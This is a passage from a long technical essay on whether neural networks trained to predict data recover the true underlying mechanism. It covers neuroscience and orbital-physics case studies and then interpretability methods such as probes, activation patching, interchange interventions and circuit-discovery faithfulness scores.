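A probable reason is that the early units change slowly, moving at most 1% of the way towards their new level each millisecond. A late unit's next value is therefore very close to its last one. A program can predict well by starting from the last value, without working out how the late unit depends on the early ones.

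In a second search, the language model was also told which connections exist, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this search predicted activity under the new pattern much better. It also recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections from early to late units. Its error in the connections was more than 30 times smaller than that of the unconstrained program, and its error in how the circuit settles after an artificial disturbance was more than five times smaller.

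Some of this improvement came directly from the added information, which ruled out connections between late units. The absence of the spurious connections was therefore given, but the signs and strengths were discovered. The information was also correct, whereas a wiring diagram from a real brain may contain mistakes.

### Planetary orbits

A mechanism should also be useful for tasks other than the original prediction. Kepler's ellipses accurately predict a planet's future positions, but Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

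Researchers simulated planets orbiting many suns and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. A transformer trained on these positions predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The researchers then trained it further on a small dataset to predict the force on the planet at each point. If its orbit predictions had been based on Newtonian quantities, a few examples should have been enough to learn the force.

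The transformer predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues also repeated the exercise on a larger scale and used symbolic regression, an automated search for an equation that fits, to find the law behind the predicted forces. The resulting law did not resemble Newton's and changed with the part of the data they used. They conclude that the transformer had learned a collection of rules of thumb instead of one law.

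The force test is a special case of a test called an inductive bias probe. For the sum table, one could give each answer an arbitrary colour and train the model on a few coloured examples. A model organised around the answers should give 17 + 58 and 30 + 45 the same colour, since both equal 75, and should often give different colours to sums with different answers. In the board game Othello, the models tended to group positions by which moves were legal instead of by the state of the board. But the transformers with belief states, described earlier, kept more information than their next prediction required, so networks don't always discard such distinctions.

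This kind of test shows what a model learns easily from new examples, so a network could still compute something like the force in a form that the extra training failed to use. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside the transformer and found a more basic problem in how it represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate symbol, so at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant ones. After training on 20 billion symbols, the best linear map from the transformer's representations of the symbols to the actual positions had an R² of about 0.86. Large distances were roughly right, but the order of nearby positions was badly scrambled. Because the force depends on distance, a model without reliable distances can't compute it.

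Liu and colleagues made three changes. They entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions had similar inputs. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, which made the model more tolerant of its own small errors when it predicted many steps ahead. They also restricted how far back the model could look. Newton's law makes this last restriction reasonable, because for a short time step Δt the next position r depends only on the last two:

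$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,r_t}{|r_t|^3}\,(\Delta t)^2$$

G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the sun, and positions are measured from the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one is the sun's pull.

With a long history, the model fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With a short history, it developed internal representations of the Newtonian force. Both methods predict orbits well, so prediction error gives little reason to prefer either. The length of the history determined which method the model used, and Liu and colleagues could choose a suitable length because they already knew that Newtonian gravity depends on the present positions.

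### More weights, fewer variables

Restricting a model can make its dynamics simpler. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, found that a more flexible rule for updating the hidden state can do so too. They simulated ten neurons whose firing rates depended on a chaotic system with three variables. The models received only the neurons' spikes, which occurred at random at those rates, so the data were noisy.

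They compared two kinds of network. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard design, computes the next state with a fixed type of formula, which becomes more flexible only with more state variables. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) uses a separate network to calculate the change in state, then adds it to the current state. According to the equations in the paper, a GRU with three state variables has 36 adjustable numbers in its update rule, while the neural ODE has 899.

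The neural ODE with three variables reconstructed the firing rates about as well as a GRU with ten. The researchers also tested how well the true variables explained each model's internal variables. This reverses the usual decoding test and penalises a model for activity that has no counterpart in the system. The true variables explained 94% of the variation in the three-variable neural ODE's internal variables and at most 69% in those of the GRUs, including much larger ones.

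So the neural ODE had simpler dynamics but a more complicated update rule. Judging simplicity by the number of weights could have led someone to choose a ten-variable GRU, whose update rule has only 330 weights, over the neural ODE, which matched the system better. Removing either the separate network or the step that adds the change to the current state made the reconstruction much worse.

The right number of variables isn't always easy to find from the data. For the more chaotic Lorenz system, neural ODEs with five or ten variables fitted the spikes better than those with three, although the true number is three. All the models also had trouble with equilibrium points that the recorded trajectories rarely approached.

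### Missing variables

An unrecorded variable can make even a perfect predictor wrong about the mechanism. Suppose neuron A copies an unrecorded neuron C after one time step, and neuron B copies C after two. B then always repeats what A did one step earlier. A model of A and B alone can predict B perfectly by assuming that A drives it, although the two aren't connected. Recording C would reveal the mistake, and so would stimulating A, because B wouldn't respond.

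The zebrafish experiment shows that missing inputs can also make the true mechanism predict poorly. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit with the signals from the eyes set to zero, and it predicted worse than a baseline that used the average of past activity. Without input, the circuit's activity died away, whereas in the simulated fish the moving stripes kept it going. When they restored the signals, the circuit's error fell to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. An analyst who lacked the signals and ranked models by prediction error would therefore have rejected the correct circuit.

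*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) analyses populations of neurons that jointly carry a few hidden variables. If the sample of recorded neurons is extremely sparse, the reconstructed dynamics can differ greatly from the true ones, even when the analyst already knows how each recorded neuron relates to those variables. In practice, the analyst would also have to estimate these relations from the recordings.

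### Recovered connections, failed forecasts

All these failures involve good predictions from the wrong mechanism, or bad predictions from a mechanism with missing inputs. In a chaotic system, predictions can fail even when the fitted mechanism is almost exactly right and has all its inputs. In *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, Yu and Huang (2025) simulated a network of 200 connected neurons and trained a second network to predict each next step from the activity of all 200. Both networks followed the same type of equation, so the second had to learn only the connection strengths.

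When the dynamics were not chaotic, it learned the connections and predicted future activity accurately. When they were chaotic, it still recovered the connections closely, but its long-run predictions failed. The two networks started in the same state and behaved alike for a while, then drifted apart. The time for which predictions remain acceptable is approximately

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\epsilon}$$

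where ε is the error after the first step, δ is the largest acceptable error, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. If δ is 1 and ε is 0.001, T is 6.9/λ. Reducing ε another thousandfold only doubles this to 13.8/λ.

A bad long-range forecast of a chaotic system is therefore weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. The second network started with the right type of equation and a complete record, which makes the recovery of the connections less surprising.

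### Animal choices and human errors

Researchers who study real animals often have only behaviour to work from. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted networks of one to four units to the choices that animals and people make as they learn from experience. These networks often outperformed classical models from psychology. This is a favourable case for small models, because a network with two units is much easier to examine than one with thousands and can suggest a strategy that nobody had thought of.

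But nobody knows the true mechanism behind these choices, so the comparison with classical models supports predictive recovery but doesn't show whether the brain follows the same steps as the small network. A model can beat established methods by a wide margin and still have the wrong connections, as the zebrafish programs did.

Leaving errors out of behavioural data can also be a mistake. *Setting Up for Failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) studies a memory task in which someone sees two coloured items and later has to recall the colour at one location. People sometimes report the other item's colour, and these swaps are more common when the two locations are close together. Radmard and colleagues trained some recurrent networks on artificial responses with this pattern of errors, and others on responses with no swaps or with swaps that were equally likely at any distance.

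Only the networks trained on the realistic errors developed internal activity that resembled recordings from macaques, including on trials without a swap. The errors were informative because the brain makes them while retrieving the memory, whereas a mistake made in copying the table gives no information about how the sums were calculated. However, the macaque evidence is qualitative, and the true mechanism is again unknown.

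### Which additions helped

Interventions helped when the model received them as inputs. Zang and colleagues tested two versions of a method that searches for compact equations, one with access to the imposed current or voltage and one without. Under new kinds of stimulation, both encoded the gates about equally well, with an R² of about 0.74. Under voltage clamp, the version with access predicted rates of change with an R² of 0.63, while the other scored −0.12, which is worse than always predicting the average. But the rates for the m gate were still wrong, even though the researchers had already added three voltage protocols designed to make the response more sensitive to the model's internal state.

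*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which recordings with interventions determine the hidden dynamics up to an affine map, which can stretch, rotate or shift the hidden variables. One condition is that different hidden states produce different readings. The paper's study of human brain recordings excludes the channels at stimulated sites because stimulation distorts their signal, but losing these channels can violate that condition. The paper's remedy requires, among other things, that the data include periods without active stimulation for every set of excluded channels.

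Structural constraints had the clearest effect on the mechanism. The wiring diagram changed the zebrafish program's connections, and the short history changed the orbit model's method. Recording more variables was necessary but not sufficient in the zebrafish experiment, where the unconstrained program had a complete record and still found a shortcut. The evidence on smaller models is mixed, since three variables were the right number for the simulated spikes but too few for decoding the neuron's gates under new stimulation. This ranking is tentative because no study compared all four additions on the same system.

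The useful constraints also came from knowledge of the mechanism, which an analyst of a new system may not have. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend testing models on kinds of stimuli that were absent from training, which doesn't require knowing the true equations. This test would have exposed the flaws in the unconstrained zebrafish program, but it is less reliable for hidden states. Under Zang and colleagues' new voltage protocols, the decoded m gate of the three-variable models still had an R² of 0.98, while its rate of change had an R² of only 0.06.

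## What interpretability methods can verify

The unconstrained zebrafish program was ordinary code, so anyone could read how it worked, but its connections did not match the fish's. A claim of mechanism recovery therefore needs evidence that the explanation matches the network, which is called faithfulness, and that the network matches the system that produced its training data. Interpretability methods, which study the inside of trained networks, mostly address faithfulness.

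Faithfulness should be the easier of the two to establish, because researchers can see every weight in a network, record its internal values without noise and repeat an experiment as often as they like. This access should let them identify a single mechanism from the evidence, if that is ever possible.

### Reading, removing and replacing

A probe is a simple model, often a linear regression, that predicts some variable from a network's activations (the values its units take on a given input). The earlier readouts of belief states and of the neuron's gates are examples. A probe can predict a variable accurately even if the network never uses that information.

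In the cosine-wave network for sums modulo 113, for example, each unit holds the sum of two stored numbers, one for each term, before squaring. Any list of 113 numbers, including the list 0 to 112, is a constant plus a mixture of waves that repeat every 113 steps. With several units at each frequency, a linear probe could therefore read the plain sum 150 from the inputs 100 and 50. The probe would be doing that addition itself, because no step in the network computes 150.

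Ablation switches off part of a network to see what stops working, as when Doshi and colleagues removed the memorising units. An important part can look useless if another part compensates for its loss. Removing a part can also break a task unrelated to it, if the rest of the network needs the steady background value it supplied. The researcher also has to choose whether to replace the part's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input, which is called resampling.

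Activation patching is more specific. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes it as three runs. The first uses a normal input, such as 100 + 50, and the second an altered one, such as 100 + 20. The third repeats one of these runs but replaces one component's activation with its value from the other. If the component's value from 100 + 20 changes the answer to 100 + 50 from 37 to 7, the component carries information about the second term. Repeating this for every connection and keeping only those that matter gives a circuit.

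### Interchange interventions

Causal abstraction tests a complete hypothesis about the network's algorithm, whereas patching locates information. The researcher assigns each variable in the proposed algorithm to a place in the network. For the hypothesis to hold, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the activations at its assigned place.

XOR is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1. Suppose a network computes it with two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, A − B) and h₂ = max(0, B − A), and outputs 1 if their sum is above 0.5. One hypothesis is that the network computes P = "A and not B" and Q = "B and not A", then outputs "P or Q", with h₁ representing P.

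An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 0), P is 1 in the source run. Putting this value into the base run changes the algorithm's output from 0 to 1. In the network, h₁ is also 1 in the source run, and putting it into the base run gives a sum of 1 and an output of 1, so the two agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all pairs of base b and source s on which they agree. With four possible inputs there are 16 pairs:

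$$\text{IIA}(P) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{Alg}_{P\leftarrow P(s)}(b) = \text{Net}_{h_1\leftarrow h_1(s)}(b)\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise. All 16 pairs match here, so the IIA is 1.

A rival algorithm computes P = "A or B" and R = "not both", then outputs "P and R". It also gives XOR on every input. P is again placed in h₁. With base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), the algorithm outputs 1, because P is 1 in the source run and R is 1 in the base run. The network outputs 0, because h₁ is 0 in the source run. Only 10 of the 16 pairs match, for an IIA of 0.625, so the test distinguishes two algorithms that give the same output on every input.

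### Every explanation of a tiny network

The test gives a clear result for two hypotheses in this example, but that doesn't mean only one hypothesis can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output that computed XOR perfectly.

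They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every subnetwork on its own, kept the ones that still computed XOR, and looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they tried placing the algorithms' variables in every possible group of units and kept the placements with an IIA of 1.

| What could differ | Test it had to pass | Number that passed |
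|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Computes XOR without the rest of the network | 85 |
| The reading of a circuit | Gates fit the activations of every unit | About 536 per circuit |
| The algorithm | IIA of 1 for some placement | Both candidates |
| The place of an algorithm | IIA of 1, with no redundant assignments | 159 across both candidates |

A unit from a second XOR network shows how one circuit can have several readings. Its activation was lowest when both inputs were 1 and highest when both were 0. Reading the unit as a logic gate requires choosing a cutoff and treating activations above it as 1. A cutoff of −0.003 makes it a "not both" gate, and a cutoff of 0.321 makes it a "neither" gate. Later gates can compensate for either choice, and this circuit had 24 consistent readings.

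As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. The count from the circuit search is a lower bound, because the researchers skipped circuits that used most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Noise in the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of readings, so it did not resolve the ambiguity.

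A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, the only part the researchers could search. These are still toy problems, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. But they think anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger models should explain why.

Some of the ambiguity seems to come from using only yes-or-no variables. The unit with two possible cuts distinguishes three cases, so "how many inputs are 1" describes it better than either gate. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for all the network's states, which IIA doesn't. The test for circuits was also lenient, because a subnetwork passed if it could compute XOR on its own, even if the whole network hardly relied on it.

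### Would the smallest explanation settle it?

Méloux and colleagues doubt that applying Occam's razor again, this time to explanations of the network, would identify the right one. They ask whether one should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out an answer. The circuit with 24 readings was one of the 12 sparsest in its network. Some of its readings are mirror images, in which two first-layer units swap the "not both" and "neither" roles. These have the same number of gates, so counting gates can't distinguish them.

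Even if there is only one smallest explanation, it could be wrong, because a trained network has spare capacity and need not work in the most economical way. In the cosine-wave solution, a single frequency is enough to put the right answer slightly ahead of the others. The smallest circuit that still answers every sum correctly might keep only a few frequencies, although the full network averages over many. That circuit would be sufficient for the task but would omit much of what the network does.

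### Many circuits with the same function

The explanations may only look like rivals because researchers describe them in too much detail. Makou and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. Their copying task requires the model to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and A B C again. They filled the sequences with words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a control condition with a natural mixture.

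An automated method removed connections one by one from each of five Pythia models, as long as the output barely changed. Three runs per model for each condition produced 75 circuits. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained different connections, so someone comparing them might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues then tried each circuit on the other bands. Connections that had seemed specific to one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands left the copying intact. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task where copying and recalling memorised answers used different components. The same procedure found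 differences in both wiring and function in those models.

The researchers conclude that discovery methods select from a set of interchangeable subnetworks, so finding one circuit doesn't identify the mechanism. This makes the 85 XOR circuits less alarming, since some may differ only in which redundant path they keep. Redundancy is a weaker explanation for the different readings and algorithms, because those describe different computations. The researchers' tests could miss accuracy differences below about one to three percentage points, depending on the model, and they didn't look for specialisation at particular word positions or within a component.

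Coarser descriptions can also mislead. Many studies check a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections the circuit is supposed to do without. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, and it hides how much the choice of connections matters.

### When a worse circuit gets a better score

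Researchers need a score to choose among circuits, and they usually choose faithfulness under intervention. They replace every signal outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches that of the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score picks the better of two circuits. Their main version is

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

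Here p_M is the intact model's distribution over possible answers to prompt x, and p_S is the circuit's. The KL divergence measures the gap between them and is zero when they are identical, so a higher score is better.

The researchers started with circuits that earlier studies had identified in four language tasks, and with ten small models with known mechanisms. They damaged each circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with the same number from outside it. They scored every version on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each version gave the intact model's answer or, for the task of completing a range of years, a valid one. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one that did worse on the second test had the higher score. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits for the language tasks.

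| Task | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name in a sentence | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a range of years | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing code documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Forming an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

When the replacement signals were zeros, the higher-scoring circuit in misranked pairs for the year task was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. In one of the models with a known mechanism, an edited circuit outscored the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, although it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The problem also affects circuits that automated methods find. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of these circuits were misranked, depending on the method.

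Not all of this counts against the score. With signals from other prompts, the median loss in the language tasks was only one percentage point, and 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs lost five points or more. The two measures also track different things. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a circuit that reverses them changes the answer but has a KL divergence of only 0.0008, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 keeps the answer but has a divergence of about 1.6. Scores based on zeros or averages were also bound to agree with the second test less often, because that test used signals from other prompts.

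Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the replaced signals, which make the circuit run in surroundings that don't normally occur. To test this, they chose 100 clear cases and restored some of the intact model's signals outside both circuits. In 96 cases, some partial restoration ranked the better circuit higher, both on new prompts and on those used in the search. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per case, which made it easier to find one that worked, and the restored signals may have carried information that the circuit couldn't compute. The result is still good evidence that the surroundings contribute. But the second test measures only answers, so the circuit that scores higher on it isn't necessarily the mechanism.

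### Different prompts, different circuits

The circuit a method finds also depends on the prompts used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much each connection in the language model GPT-2 small affected the output on individual prompts. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. When the effect was estimated with a popular fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

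They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by sampling with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average was 0.56 over three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. When they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones instead, the average was about 0.8.

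The method's settings mattered even more. For the year task in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, two variants of one method found circuits with 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Yet the circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. This is more troubling than the results for choosing names, where the circuits disagreed with the same model on 69% to 82% of prompts and so explained little.

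Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the ambiguity in the XOR networks. More prompts or better approximations might reduce the instability, whereas the XOR ambiguity remains even after testing every possible input. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. This threshold seems useful for claims about particular connections, but the copying experiment suggests circuits with less overlap can still compute the same thing.

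### Networks trained to be readable

If ordinary networks are too tangled to explain, researchers can train less tangled ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task well with all other nodes held at their average values. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

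The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two units in an early layer detect an opening quotation mark and register whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the detection signal to find the mark and copies the signal for its type to the end of the string. Deleting the circuits' nodes from the full model severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

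The best evidence that an explanation of a model is faithful is a correct prediction. The circuit for counting nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text, so long lists should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues found these mistakes in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation that only fitted the original examples probably would not have predicted them.

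*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but questioned whether those circuits reflect how the models work. One test searched for a circuit that performed a nonsense task the model was never trained to do, predicting "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for predicting the right pronoun. The same search might therefore also assemble a misleading circuit for a real task.

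Another test used sentences with two people, where the pronoun had to match the first. The searches for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required performance, but many of the circuits they found failed when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of those same-gender sentences right, so it can't have relied on that shortcut.

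The criticism is about the search, and sparse training may still be worthwhile. The replication also replaced the other nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and it acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. However, Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, and chose them because they seemed simple. The bracket circuit has passed a test that the two-person circuits failed, so it seems best to judge each circuit by its own predictions.

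How necessary a circuit is also varies. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports results for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. Circuits of 20 neurons reproduced the model's probability for the right word almost exactly on average, and removing them cut that probability to a median of 12% of its original value. But for some prompts much of the probability remained, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word.

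### Stronger checks

Researchers can test a discovery method on a network whose mechanism is already known. Tracr produces such networks by compiling a program into the weights of a transformer. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* reports that its method recovered the true circuits of two of these networks perfectly. Such tests rule out methods that fail even in easy cases, but compiled networks may lack the redundancy that training produces. Across the automated methods, and using signals from other prompts, Geng and colleagues found misranking in 18.0% of pairs for the language tasks and 8.7% for the models with known mechanisms. Even a known mechanism can be hard to write as a circuit. The published diagram for one of these models has 30 connections, but the circuit needed 587 to run as the original did.

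New interventions test an explanation on cases that weren't used to choose it, as the long lists of brackets did. But they have to differ in kind from the earlier interventions. The XOR explanations had already passed every interchange between possible inputs, so further interchanges couldn't distinguish between them. Setting a unit to a value that no input produces might distinguish between them, but the network's behaviour at that value may have little to do with how it normally works.

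A description-length criterion applies the two-part code to explanations. The first part states the algorithm and where it sits in the network, and the second corrects its predictions of the activations. Suppose the unit with two possible cuts has the same value for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and all four inputs are equally common. If "not both" is true, the input may contain no 1s or a single 1, and specifying which takes 0.92 bits on average. Since "not both" is true for three-quarters of inputs, the corrections average 0.69 bits per input. The "neither" reading also requires 0.69 bits, while "how many inputs are 1" requires none. If the count takes 10 more bits to state than either reading, it gives the shorter total description after about 15 inputs.

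The criterion therefore replaces two arbitrary readings with a better one, and it penalises a circuit that reproduces the outputs but gets the activations wrong. It can't distinguish between mirror images of equal length. The ranking can also depend on the choice of coding language and of how precisely to record the activations.

A proof of performance uses the weights to guarantee that a network is right on every input, or on some minimum share of them. For the sums, one can run all 12,769 cases, but this soon becomes impossible with more inputs. An explanation of the network can reduce the work. In the cosine-wave network with all 56 frequencies, the main term of the score is 1 for the right answer and about −0.01 for every wrong one. If the weights show that the remaining terms never exceed 0.5 in size, the right answer scores at least 0.5 and each wrong answer at most 0.49. This proves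 that the network is correct on the whole table without running every case.

If the explanation had missed an important part of the network, the remaining terms would be too large for this argument to work. A successful proof doesn't make the explanation unique, because a different account of the same weights might also give a valid bound. The proof also requires a definition of the correct output. This is easy to give for (a + b) mod 113, but someone who used the copyist's tables as the standard could prove that a network perfectly reproduces the copyist's habit at multiples of ten.

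### From the network to the system

Even a perfect explanation of the network can leave the source undecided. A network that adds positions on a circle works much more like the table maker who turned a dial than the one who added and took the remainder. But both makers produce the same tables, so the same training would give the same network in either case. Let M₁ and M₂ be two mechanisms that give every possible record D the same probability, and let W be the weights of a network trained on D. Then

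$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid W)}{P(M_2 \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid M_1)\,P(M_1)}{P(W \mid M_2)\,P(M_2)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

because the mechanism can affect the weights only through the record. Nothing inside the network can shift the odds between the two makers. The circles tell us about the network's architecture and training, and about structure that any maker's table would contain.

To shift the odds, someone has to intervene on the real system as well as the network. This works like an interchange intervention, except that the real system replaces the proposed algorithm. If we push the first maker's dial forward by one mark halfway through a calculation, the answer goes up by one. Rotating the corresponding activations by one step should also raise the network's answer by one. If we change the 150 on the second maker's scrap paper to 160, the answer changes from 37 to 47. This change has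 no natural counterpart in the network, which never computes 150. The comparison would show that the network matches the first maker's dial rather than the second maker's paper.

Matched interventions have the same difficulties as the tests on networks. Researchers have to decide which activations correspond to the dial, and several choices may pass the test. The system is also harder to work with than a network, because the measurements are noisy and some variables are inaccessible. Where nobody can intervene, researchers have to rely on independent knowledge, such as the wiring diagram in the zebrafish experiment or the fact that a source's letters are misprints of its current state.

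Interpretability can still show where such knowledge is needed. In a network that has learned the copyist's habit, an analyst might notice that the stored numbers for 10 and 11 are the same and break the regular wave. This finding accurately describes the network and raises a question that the predictions alone might not have raised, which is whether the break came from the sums or from the copying. To answer it, the analyst would have to look at the maker's original table or watch the copyist at work.

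| Kind of recovery | Test needed | What passing rules out | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive recovery | Predict fresh records and compare the error with the noise limit | Memorised random errors and large missed regularities | The model reproduces patterned errors, or misses effects that the noise hides |
| Function recovery | Compare outputs with error-free ones over the full range of inputs | Copied recording errors and shortcuts that change the output | Any internal method that gives the same outputs |
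| State recovery | Fit a probe to the system's known states and test it under new conditions | The network lacks the information, or has it only under familiar conditions | The network doesn't use the variable or updates it wrongly |
| Mechanism recovery | Make matched interventions on the system and the network, including kinds not used to match their parts | Mechanisms that respond differently to these interventions | Mechanisms that differ only in finer detail or under untested interventions |
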